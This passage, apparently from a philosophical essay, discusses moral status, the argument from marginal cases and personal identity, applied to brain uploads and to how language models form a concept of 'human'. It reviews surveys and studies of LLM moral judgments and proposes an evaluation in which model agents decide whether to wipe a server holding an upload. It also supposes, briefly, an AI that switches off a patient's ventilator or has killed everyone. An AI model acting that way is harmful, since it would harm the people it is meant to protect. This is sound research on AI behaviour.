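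The conclusion leaves open whether both the humans and the animals have full moral status or neither do. Evelyn Pluhar, in *Beyond Prejudice* (1995), calls this the biconditional version, because on it certain humans have full moral status if and only if animals with similar minds do. To decide between the two possibilities, you need to be more confident about one group than about the other.

Peter Singer uses the argument to raise the status of animals. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he asks whether a scientist who experiments on an animal would be willing to do the same to an orphaned human infant with a similar or lower level of awareness. If not, the scientist shows a bias towards his own species, which Singer calls speciesism. Singer proposes giving equal weight to equal interests, so that a pig's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human.

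Tom Regan goes further in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), arguing that all "subjects-of-a-life" have equal inherent value. These are beings with beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and a welfare of their own, and Regan thinks normal mammals over a year old clearly qualify. He treats being a subject-of-a-life as sufficient but not necessary for inherent value, so he leaves open whether a permanently unconscious human has such value on some other basis.

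Someone who is very sure that experiments on pigs are acceptable can run the argument in reverse, as R. G. Frey did in *Vivisection, Morals and Medicine* (1983). He thought the benefits justified some animal experiments, and could find no reason why human life must always be worth more than animal life. So he reluctantly accepted that experiments on some severely impaired humans could be justified too.

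Singer says in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that he wants to raise the status of animals, not to lower that of any human. His view of pain does raise the status of animals. But his view of killing lowers the status of some humans, because he argues that killing a newborn is not equivalent to killing a person and that parents may sometimes choose to end a severely disabled infant's life.

Ordinary data show people protecting disabled humans and eating pigs. A system learning a concept of "human" from these data would find no single rule about mental capacities that fits both practices. If engineers pushed it towards a consistent rule of this kind, it could end up either protecting the pigs or neglecting the humans.

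### Replies based on the kind of being

In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), Carl Cohen argues that rights belong to beings of a kind that can make moral judgments, and that we shouldn't test humans for this ability one at a time. Humans are such a kind, so on his view a human who can't make these judgments because of a disability still has rights. The philosopher Tibor Machan makes a similar point with a broken chair, which is still a chair even though nobody can sit on it.

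This reply fits how most people think about disability, since they regard a human who can't speak, but not a pig, as having missed out on something. But it doesn't explain why an individual's rights should depend on what others of its kind can do. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that had somehow learned to read and write. It would be odd to refuse it a place at a university because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. University places depend on ability more than basic rights do, but it would be just as odd to experiment on this chimpanzee because other chimpanzees can't read.

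Cohen's argument also depends on which kind counts. A vegetative patient belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*, but she also belongs to the kinds "mammals" and "beings that can't now think", so Cohen needs a reason to pick the species. If he has one, an upload doesn't belong to the right kind. If we classify it as software instead, it resembles Rachels's chimpanzee, because it can reason and most software can't. Cohen could say that uploads are a new kind of moral being, but he would then be admitting them because of their own abilities.

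Matthew Liao looks for something that each human actually has. In *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010), he proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that normally produce the ability to act for moral reasons. A disabled infant already has these genes, so Liao isn't appealing to what the infant might become. The account also doesn't openly favour our species, since an alien could have an equivalent basis.

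Suppose two infants have minds that will never develop beyond a very simple level. One has normal genes but suffered brain damage in the womb, while the other has a faulty gene that prevented the brain from developing. Liao's account clearly gives rights to the first but may not give them to the second, although their lives will be exactly alike. This genetic difference hardly seems enough to decide whether someone may kill them. Liao can reply that very few humans lack the genetic basis altogether. He can also reply that he offers only a sufficient condition, so the second infant could have rights for another reason, but he would then have to say what that reason is.

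An upload has no genes. We could extend Liao's account to any physical code that would produce a moral agent under the right conditions, and an upload's program would then qualify. But so would every stored backup of it, because each would also produce a moral agent if run.

Shelly Kagan, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), suggests that how much a being counts morally depends on whether it could have been a person, a view he calls modal personism. A woman whose brain was damaged at birth isn't a person in the philosophers' sense, but she would have been one if the birth had gone well, whereas no pig could have been a person. Kagan thinks she therefore counts for more than an animal with the same mental life, though perhaps for less than an actual person.

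This explains the feeling that she has suffered a misfortune. But the word "could" covers too much. If scientists had Tooley's chemical, which turns kittens into thinking cats, any kitten could have been a person. Kagan has to exclude such remote possibilities while keeping the possibility that the birth went well. He also has trouble with the infant with the faulty gene, because it isn't clear that the same infant could have existed without it.

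An ordinary upload is already a person if it is conscious and can reason, so we don't need Kagan's view for that case. His view is more useful for an upload whose owners have deleted its ability to reason, since it plainly could have remained a person. But the limits of "could" are even harder to set for software. For example, someone could overwrite the hospital's billing program with a scan of Dave's brain, but nobody would conclude that the billing program could have been a person.

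### Replies based on relationships and loyalty

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a profound cognitive disability, argues in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that being a person in the moral sense depends on one's place in human relationships, especially those of parents and children. She thinks it is a mistake to search for a special capacity instead. She argues that when we harm a child, we also fail to respect the care that someone has put into raising her. Her view doesn't require that anyone currently love the person, because even a forgotten orphan is some mother's child.

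This reply covers every born human, including the anencephalic infant. It also explains why a family's duties to a daughter don't depend on her test scores. Critics answer that relationships can give us special duties to someone without giving that person a higher status in the eyes of strangers. I owe my sister more than I owe yours, but that doesn't make her more valuable. People also have close relationships with their dogs. Kittay can say that a dog isn't anyone's child, but then it is unclear whether moral status rests on relationships or on being born to humans.

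If an upload of Dave is the same person as Dave, he is still his mother's child. Otherwise he depends on new relationships, and Dave's daughter might love him or want nothing to do with him. Emma, the emulation averaged from thousands of brains, has no parents and begins with no friends. A system that protected beings because of their relationships would protect Emma least, even though she has nobody else to defend her.

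Bernard Williams, who devised the torture cases, defends a broader loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that our moral outlook is a human one, and that within it "she's a human being" is a perfectly good reason to help someone. He doesn't claim that humans are important to the universe. He imagines that wise and well-meaning aliens arrive and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks it would be reasonable for us to resist them, even if their calculations were correct, because we are on the human side.

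An obvious objection is that racists could say the same about their race. Williams replies that racists rarely treat race as a reason in itself. They usually invent further claims, for instance that the other race is stupid or dangerous, which suggests that they don't think race is enough of a reason. This is true of many racists, but some people have been loyal to their own tribe or nation without feeling any need to justify it, and that didn't make it right to enslave outsiders. It also matters how far the loyalty goes. It is easy to sympathise with people who fight back when aliens try to destroy them, but raising pigs in tiny cages for cheaper bacon is not self-defence.

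An AI system isn't human, so it can't justify favouring humans by appealing to loyalty to its own kind. It could still act on people's behalf, as a lawyer favours a client who isn't a relative. But it would need to know whom those people regard as "us", and they haven't yet had to decide whether that includes uploads.

### Objections to the comparison itself

Kittay also objects that philosophers often compare people like Sesha, whom they call "the severely retarded," with dogs or pigs without having spent time with any such person. Sesha can't talk, but she loves music and responds to people with great warmth. If philosophers underestimate such people, many of the humans in their examples have greater capacities than a pig. This weakens some versions of the argument but not all, since an anencephalic infant does have less of a mental life than a pig.

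Licia Carlson, in *The Faces of Intellectual Disability* (2010), points out that people who ran institutions used to describe disabled inmates as animals, which helped them justify treating the inmates terribly. She also objects that disabled people usually appear in these arguments only to prove something about someone else. Sunaura Taylor, a disabled artist and writer who campaigns for animals, shares Singer's concern for them. But in *Beasts of Burden* (2017), she criticises him for judging the value of lives by mental capacity, and argues that ranking lives this way harms both disabled people and animals.

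The harmful history of comparing disabled people to animals gives us a reason to distrust our sense of which premises are obvious, as well as outsiders' guesses about what a disabled person's life is like. It doesn't make a premise false, and a philosopher could avoid the comparison by using an imaginary human without changing the logic. A language model trained on thousands of passages that make the comparison could learn to associate disabled people with animals, whatever each philosopher was trying to prove.

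### The grounds compared

Each row below gives a possible ground for full moral status and whether it applies. The upload is an exact, conscious copy of an ordinary adult's mind, and the profoundly disabled adult has had the disability since birth.

| Ground | Vegetative patient | Anencephalic infant | Profoundly disabled adult | Upload | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and self-awareness | No | No | Often not | Yes | Doubtful |
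| Consciousness | No, if the diagnosis is right | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membership of a rational kind (Cohen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the kind is a species | No |
| Genetic basis of moral agency (Liao) | Yes | Depends on the cause | Usually | No | No |
| Could have been a person (Kagan) | Yes | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Yes, and already is one | No |
| Human relationships (Kittay) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
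| Loyalty to fellow humans (Williams) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whom people count as "us" | No |

The answers for a person with advanced dementia are mostly the same as those for the profoundly disabled adult. Kagan's ground applies more clearly to the person with dementia, though, because he actually was a person.

Protection based on species covers all born humans but tends to exclude uploads. If it is based on capacities instead, uploads can qualify, but patients in a vegetative state tend not to, and often cognitively disabled adults don't either. This happens because any criterion that depends only on the body or only on the mind excludes those who have just the other.

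Kagan's ground comes closest to covering everyone in the table except the pig, but only if we can say what "could have been" means. Kittay's and Williams's grounds might also cover all the humans, but whether they cover the upload depends on how other people feel about it.

### Rules with several sufficient grounds

One possible solution is to allow more than one ground for full moral status. A being could have that status if it is a living, born human organism *or* has the mental capacities of a person. This works like the either-way rule in the toy classifier, and it covers every human in the table as well as the upload.

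In *Moral Status* (1997), Warren gave up the idea that a single property determines moral status and proposed seven principles instead. One gives full moral rights to every moral agent, which would include an upload that could act for moral reasons. Another gives the same rights, within the limits of their own capacities, to humans who can feel but aren't moral agents. This protects newborns and people with dementia but not permanently vegetative patients, though Warren thought we should often respect other people's concern for such patients.

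A status can have several sufficient grounds. For example, you can be a citizen of a country because you were born there or because you passed a test. But a country can simply decide who its citizens are, whereas each ground for moral status needs its own justification. People who make the argument from marginal cases object that being a human organism is an arbitrary ground. Adding a second ground won't satisfy someone who defends pigs if pigs still don't qualify.

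Adding grounds for moral status can also only make a rule more inclusive. If one of the grounds is mistaken, the system will protect beings that don't matter, possibly by sacrificing beings that do. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one upload on a server, and a generator can power either the server or a patient's ventilator. If the rule gives each copy full moral status and the system tries to save as many beings as it can, it will switch off the ventilator, and the patient will have died for nothing if uploads aren't conscious.

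The rule can still leave someone out. Ruth, a hypothetical woman with a profound cognitive disability, recognises her family but can't reason or talk, and has little idea of herself as a separate being. The rule protects her because she is a human organism, and it protects Dave's upload because he can think. An upload of Ruth would qualify on neither ground, since it would be neither a human organism nor a person in the philosophers' sense. Yet if uploads are conscious, hers would enjoy the same songs and fear the same strangers as she does. In the seven-feature version of the toy rule, Ruth scores 0.75 and Dave's upload scores 0.60, both above the 0.5 threshold, but Ruth's upload scores 0.15.

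We could add consciousness as a third ground for full moral status. This would protect Ruth's upload, but it would also give every pig full moral status. Singer and Regan might welcome much of this, but most people who write protective instructions would not. Or we could limit the third ground to conscious beings copied from humans. A critic would then repeat the argument from marginal cases, with an upload in place of the disabled human, and ask why a mind copied from a human should matter more than an equally simple mind that grew in a pig.

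Roderick Long suggests that a being that has developed the capacity for moral agency keeps its status even if it later loses that capacity. If this were added as a ground for protection, owners could no longer remove an upload's protection by deleting its ability to reason. The added ground would also cover an upload of someone with dementia, but not Ruth's upload, because Ruth never had the capacity.

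A rule with several grounds is still probably the best option for someone who is confident that both Ruth and Dave's upload matter, since each ground alone has trouble with one of them. But such a rule either leaves a gap in its protection or also protects a large number of pigs, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between the beings it protects.

### When someone's character changes

Someone whose character changes usually keeps full moral status on almost any of these grounds. A man who loses his conscience might be an exception, since he can no longer act for moral reasons. Cohen would still protect him because of his kind, and Liao because of his genes. People tend instead to doubt whether he is the same man.

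The classic example is Phineas Gage, a mild and responsible man until 1848, when an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. He became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested which mental changes produce this reaction in *The essential moral self*. They told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings and rated their agreement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

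| What Jim loses | Average rating (higher means less like Jim) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His memories of his life | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Jim seemed more changed after losing his conscience than after losing every memory of his own past, although philosophers since Locke have mostly emphasised memory. In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone, from 0% to 100%, if it removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, compared with 51.8% for personality and 39.2% for memories. Among the memories, losing cherished ones of one's parents scored 53.4%, while forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20.4%. Moral traits also mattered most in three further experiments, about souls, reincarnation and an old friend seen after 40 years. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in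 a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

The result also seems to hold for real illnesses. Strohminger and Nichols later surveyed 248 people whose relatives had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS, a disease that mainly affects movement. In *Your Brain, Your Disease, Your Self*, published in The New York Times, they report that damage to the moral faculty predicted whether a relative seemed like a different person better than anything else did, including memory loss.

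But it's unclear what participants mean when they deny that the patient is still Jim. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many such experiments fail to distinguish identity from similarity. If Jim comes home cruel, his wife may say he isn't the man she married, but she won't expect the bank to cancel his debts. De Freitas and co-authors (2018) replied that people really do see moral goodness as the quality that defines a person, so that to remove it is to "eliminate the person."

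Schwenkler and colleagues tested this in *One—But Not the Same* by asking simpler questions about Jim. As before, people agreed less that he was "still Jim" when he had no conscience. But when asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors, 93% of readers of that version said one, as did 91% of those who read that he had no memories and 86% of those who read that his mind was unchanged. Nearly everyone also agreed that the patient after the operation was born in Chicago, where Jim grew up. In a similar experiment about Gage, with 268 people in the final analysis, 92–93% counted one person whether he had become kinder or crueller.

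Nichols and Strohminger have since adopted much the same view. They worked with Vilius Dranseika, one of the critics, on an experiment that used the two Lithuanian phrases for "the same". According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, they concluded that people regard someone whose morals have changed as "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact", meaning very different but still the same individual.

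This is strong evidence about patients like Jim, but one body lies on the operating table throughout his story, so participants may simply have counted bodies. The results are less clear when the story separates the brain from the body. In the brain-swap experiment by Everett and colleagues, the share of participants who said neither patient was their loved one rose from 18% when the swap caused no mental changes to 40% when both patients lost their conscience.

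The evidence therefore supports treating "he isn't my father any more" as a remark about character when the patient keeps his own body. An upload is a harder case because the body changes. "Is he still Dave?" would be a poor question to ask people about an upload, since they might answer by thinking about his character. It would be better to ask how many people there are and where the upload was born.

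## What people and language models say about these beings

The toy classifier had no examples of uploads, but the training text of language models discusses them at length. It includes novels about people who live on inside computers, philosophy papers about brain transplants, and court rulings about fetuses and patients in a vegetative state. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes every current language model as containing a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature. That may overstate how accurately models reproduce it, but a good one can certainly explain what Locke, Warren and Olson would each say about the copy on the hospital's server. Language models may therefore have enough examples of uploads and borderline beings.

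A model trained on such text has at least come across the question, unlike the toy classifier, but the text doesn't supply agreed answers. In fiction, the author decides whether an upload is conscious, and an upload that narrates the story is usually presented as conscious from the first sentence. A model could learn from many such stories that uploads are people, but it would be learning a storytelling convention, which isn't evidence about real uploads. Philosophers argue for both answers. Judges have ruled on fetuses and vegetative patients, but never on an upload. People who write software manuals assume that an administrator may stop any running program, which would include an upload.

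*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) explains that language models' answers broadly reflect the distribution of views in their training text. Where writers disagree, as they do about these beings, a model therefore learns several views and when people tend to express each one, which is closer to a record of disagreement than to a single concept. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "LLM pluralism" for a related problem, in which a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

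The context may determine which view a model expresses. Asked about an upload in a philosophical discussion, the model might answer that a conscious upload is a person. But if the same upload appears in a maintenance ticket as a process using too much memory, the most similar training text is about deleting files. This is a guess, and the further training that companies use to turn models into assistants could make them more consistent. Still, the possibility makes a model's fluent discussion of uploads weak evidence of how it would treat one.

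### How much mind people see in a fetus

Surveys show more directly what people think. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and Gerald Schiff, a man who had been in a persistent vegetative state for six months. Some visitors chose a mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and judged which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. Others made personal judgments about the pairs, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

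The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while "agency" included self-control, memory, planning and thought. People tended to be more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher in experience (a correlation of 0.85), and to think that characters higher in agency deserved more punishment if they caused a death (0.82). Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people see minds as having just these two components. The two scores are still useful for comparing the borderline beings.

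Visitors rated the fetus and Gerald Schiff low on agency and in the middle on experience. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) interprets the middle scores as disagreement about whether these two can feel anything. This is plausible, but an average can't prove it. The average would be in the middle if half the visitors thought a fetus feels as much as a baby and half thought it feels nothing, but also if everyone thought a fetus feels a little. In the first case, a system that learned the average would have a view that no visitor held.

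Gray and colleagues found that Republicans rated the fetus higher in agency than Democrats did, but this is weak evidence that the disagreement follows party lines. They ran 234 comparisons between groups of this kind and 23 were statistically significant, when about 12 would be by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. The visitors had also found the website themselves, so they weren't a representative sample. Nobody asked them whether a fetus is human, and the description they read already called it "a human fetus".

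### Digital brains in a survey about AI

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey used representative samples of US adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in spring 2023, 1,169 people rated how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, from 1 (less) to 5 (more). The table gives the results for eight of these kinds.

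| Kind of AI | Average concern (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 |
| Machine-like factory robots | 2.78 |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 |

Copies of human brains scored highest, at 3.43, which is encouraging if you hope public opinion would protect uploads. But they scored only 0.09 more than companion robots, which merely resemble humans. The list didn't include ordinary humans, so we can't tell whether 3.43 is close to the concern people would show for one.

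The survey also classified the copies in advance. At the start, and again on each page where the term appeared, participants read a definition of robots and AIs that listed "virtual copies of human brains" as one example of things people build. Participants who thought of an upload as a person who had moved into a computer had no way to say so. The researchers deliberately left the 11 kinds unexplained, partly to see how people would interpret the words, so one participant might have imagined a conscious copy of a particular person while another imagined a very detailed medical file.

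Adding the word "sentient" to a survey question can change the answers considerably. In a separate 2023 sample, 55.7% agreed that robots and AIs deserve respect, compared with 71.1% of those asked about "sentient" ones. Similarly, 29.7% agreed that it is wrong to reprogram them without their consent, compared with 45.2% when the question said "sentient". Fewer than half therefore objected to reprogramming even sentient robots and AIs, and an upload's owners would have to reprogram it to remove its grief or its fear of death.

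Experiments suggest that the description causes such differences. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised people's moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. Answers to a survey about uploads will therefore depend partly on how the survey describes them.

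People attribute very little feeling to the AI systems they know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people attributed more agency but less experience to each of eight real AI systems than to a human fetus. People might give an upload similar ratings if they thought of it as an AI system, but might rate it near an adult human on both agency and experience if they thought of it as the person who was uploaded.

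### Who approves of uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants, who read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body then falls to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants who cared more about moral purity, or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned the scientist more. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved of him more.

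Religious belief seems to matter too. In a 2023 study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues told 1,007 people the same kind of story. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among those who thought the conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some form of afterlife. These differences are real but modest, and all three averages are close to the middle of the scale.

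Participants rated statements about the scientist's conduct, such as whether he "acted in a morally correct way", so their approval of uploading doesn't show that they believed the upload was human or was the scientist. A participant could think that he had every right to upload himself and also that he died instead of surviving as the upload. In the story, *he* also wakes up in the computer, a wording that assumes the upload is the scientist.

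Two of the 2018 results bear on identity, but they point in different directions. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which would be odd if they thought the scientist had killed himself. But it made no difference whether his body died during the procedure. If the body survives, either it or the upload could be the scientist, and Chalmers thinks this is why it seems so natural to say that DigiDave isn't Dave. Participants who were thinking hard about identity would probably have reacted to that change. Most of them may simply have accepted the story as told.

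Opinion may also be changing. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports that favourability towards uploading has risen significantly over the last few years, although awareness of it has hardly changed. The study used a website that told the stories of two fictional uploaded characters, which may have made participants more sympathetic. But if the trend is real, a model trained on today's text will learn attitudes that could be out of date by the time uploads exist.

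### Who pays the debts after a brain swap

In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) studied what people think happens to someone's obligations when their mind or body changes. They first told 289 participants about a woman who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket and then has part of her brain replaced, which makes her lose either her conscience or her memory of how to swim. As in the experiments by Strohminger and Nichols, participants thought she had changed more if she lost her conscience. But 87% said she still had to repay the loan and 92% said she still had to pay the ticket, and it made no difference which she had lost. This supports the view that "she's a different person" is usually a remark about character.

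Protzko and colleagues then gave 300 people a hypothetical case that separates the mind from the body. Jane owes $2,000 when she crashes her car into Anne's, and surgeons put each woman's brain into the other's head. Respondents chose which account the bank should take the money from. Of the 257 who didn't cancel the debt, 50% took it all from Jane's old account and 21% took it all from Anne's. The researchers think the 50% believed that the debt stays with Jane's body.

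That interpretation is doubtful. Someone who thinks that Jane is now the woman with Anne's body and Jane's brain could still think that Jane owns her old account. They would then choose the same account as someone who thinks that the debt stays with Jane's body.

A larger study of 1,500 Americans included a clearer question. Participants divided the 20 months John had to serve in prison between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it". The table shows how the 77% who understood that John's memories had moved with his brain answered this and three other questions. Many of the others split the obligation or privilege between the two patients.

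| Question | Entirely the patient with John's mind | Entirely the patient with John's body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% |
| Who may drive the car? | 25% | 13% |
| Who may sleep with the spouse? | 26% | 21% |

No answer had a majority on any question, and the balance between mind and body changed from one question to the next. If a system learned from the prison answers that John goes where his mind goes, it would be applying a rule that only a minority accepted on that question and even fewer accepted on the car question.

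Protzko and colleagues also asked 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers and 679 other people where John was after the operation. Of the professionals, 40% said he was in the room with his old body, compared with 32% of the others. In the study by Everett and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people identified a loved one by the body. We probably care more about the mind when we're thinking of our own mother than of a stranger who owes money, as John does.

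The professionals may also prefer a test that they can check and enforce, as Protzko and colleagues suggest. That seems reasonable in their work, since a bank can take a fingerprint from Dave's body, whereas every copy of Dave knows his PIN. But the same test could be a bad guide to whom the hospital should protect, because an upload would have no standing under it.

### What language models answer

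Early research on how language models describe minds is now mainly of historical interest. In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 whether 80 psychological traits would show up in a brain scan. Half the traits were thoughts, such as telling right from wrong, and half were emotions or actions. People tend to say that thoughts are less likely to show up, as if the mind were partly separate from the brain. GPT-3 showed the same tendency more weakly, with a gap of 0.09 between the two kinds of trait on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for people.

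This bears on uploads, because anyone who thinks that thoughts don't show up in the brain has a reason to doubt that copying a brain would copy them. But the newer model's answers depended heavily on trivial changes in wording. When asked whether "a thought" would show up, GPT-3.5 almost always answered no, although it answered yes for emotions and actions, a gap of 0.99. With "this thought" and the matching phrases for the other traits, it answered no to nearly everything, and the gap shrank to 0.02. This suggests that its answers didn't reflect a settled view about minds and brains.

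A larger study, *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), tested how models compare humans with animals. It gave 17 models 1,003 statements such as "I love my new leather jacket made from genuine pig skin". On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. These answers are consistent, since many people know what "speciesist" means and still see nothing wrong with leather. The moral judgments resembled Western custom, with models condemning 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. More capable models weren't consistently more likely to recognise speciesism or to condemn it.

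The researchers then gave seven models moral dilemmas from earlier studies of people. In one set, two boats are sinking and a rescuer can save only one. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people do. But when a description gave the human and the animal equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species, and when it made the animal more capable, they tended to save the animal. Most adults, by contrast, would save a human stranger over a chimpanzee even if the human were less intelligent.

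Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the models may base their choices on mental capacities rather than species. This would explain both results, because a model given only "one human and ten pigs" would treat the human as having greater capacities. If they are right, the models' rule is closer to Warren's list than to the biological concept of a human. In the hospital, such a rule would help Dave's upload but could deny Ruth, the woman with a profound cognitive disability, the protection most people would give her without hesitation.

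There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current. The researchers assume that the questionnaires were in the models' training data, so a model might have learned which answers look good. And Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that biases from how the options were presented had confounded earlier results on models' moral judgments, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to the form of the prompt. For example, if a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, and the human always comes first, the researchers will record a preference for humans that doesn't exist.

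Neither the brain-scan questions nor the animal dilemmas were about fetuses or uploads. A newer benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute's *MORU*, comes closer. It has 201 scenarios, 67 in each of three languages, about beings that include alien organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, vulnerable humans and digital minds. According to an online introduction, *MORU* is meant to test whether a model that has learned compassion for one kind of being, such as pigs, will extend it to others. But a model could get a perfect score without counting digital minds as human, just as you can be kind to a dog without thinking it is a person.

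### Reporting a category and acting on it

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Americans would call a ten-week fetus a human being, and a poll confirms it. The model has learned something about Americans, but it might still give its own answer when asked whether the fetus is human. It might follow yet another rule when deciding whether to warn a doctor about a prescription, which is the only one of these three tasks that affects the fetus.

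Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites research suggesting that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently in decisions. Many people have the same problem, but unlike most people, a model might be put in charge of a thousand servers.

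An experiment could separately measure a model's predictions of public opinion, its own stated view and its actions. Researchers would run many copies of the same model in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. They would ask some copies to estimate what share of the public calls an upload human, and ask others whether an upload is human. The rest would work as agents in a simulated hospital under the instruction "do not let any human come to harm". Their routine tasks would include a request to free up space by wiping a server, and they could read in the server's notes that it is running a copy of a former patient's brain. Nobody would use the word "human" about the copy or ask the agents for a moral opinion.

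A careful agent might refuse to wipe *any* server that holds irreplaceable data, so half of the agents would do the same job without the instruction about humans, as a comparison group. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% refuse without the instruction and 95% refuse with it. That large difference would suggest that the model's working category of "human" includes the upload. If 70% refuse either way, the refusals probably reflect only caution about data, even if the model classifies uploads as human beings in conversation. Researchers would also need to reword the notes and change the order of the tasks, because such details easily affect models' answers.

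A further change would test whether the agents are just acting on their predictions about people. Half of them would find a local survey in the hospital's files showing that 90% of residents regard uploads as human, and the other half would find one showing that 10% do. The model's predictions about residents should follow the survey. If its refusals change too, it is probably deferring to what it thinks people would say, so it could protect an upload in one town but delete it in another.

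The test needs a slight change for the fetus. An agent checking prescriptions might warn a doctor about a drug that injures fetuses only because hospital software normally gives such warnings. Comparing agents with and without the instruction also controls for this, but if a model almost always gives the warning anyway, the instruction can make little difference. The researchers could then use a less routine decision, such as whether to delay the pregnant woman's own treatment.

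Because uploads don't exist, a model may reasonably treat the notes on the server as mistaken or as part of a test. Researchers could ask separate copies of the model to estimate the probability that the server holds a working copy of a brain. If the estimate is 2%, a decision to wipe the server reveals little about whether the model would count a real upload as human.

Berent and Sansiveri compared models' answers with people's, as did Jotautaitė and colleagues. Neither team compared a model's answers about a fetus or an upload with its actions toward one, so we can't tell from their results which category would guide an AI system in a hospital.

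Researchers might learn more by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish sentences about humans from sentences about animals and machines. They could then see how the probe classifies a sentence about an upload. But a probe trained on sentences about ordinary humans, pigs and computers has the same problem as the toy classifier, because it could sort those sentences equally well by species or by mental capacity.

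To avoid this, the researchers would have to include cases that separate the two, such as vegetative patients and intelligent aliens. They would also have to show that the feature affects what the model does, for example by strengthening or weakening it while the model works through the maintenance ticket. If weakening the feature makes the model wipe the upload's server but doesn't make it more careless with other data, the feature probably influences the decision. If the model behaves the same way as before, it may use the feature only when it talks about humans.

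## Using a concept whose boundary is disputed

Even if engineers knew exactly which feature a model used for "human", they would still have to decide whether it was the right one, and the system would have to operate in the meantime. A mistake about the boundary could kill one patient in a hospital, and a system ordered to "prevent human extinction" could make the same mistake about everyone.

### Whether humanity has gone extinct

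Suppose everyone alive in some future century chooses destructive uploading. The last human body dies, and ten billion uploads carry on working, arguing and falling in love. A system told to prevent human extinction has to decide beforehand whether to help these people or stop them.

The usual definitions of an existential risk, several of which Sauchelli examines in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, don't settle this. Nick Bostrom's definition covers anything that threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Hilary Greaves defines an existential risk as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, and she wouldn't be worried merely because our descendants had evolved into another species. Toby Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new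 kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

Ord's clause would cover the uploads, if they can act for moral reasons. But it might also cover an AI system that had killed everyone, because a moral agent can behave terribly. Sauchelli thinks these writers need a conception of "us" that is broad enough to include some of our descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. The argument goes roughly like this:

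1. We care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is *our* survival.
2. So "humanity" in these definitions should refer to whatever we are.
3. On the biological account we are organisms, and on the psychological account we are minds.
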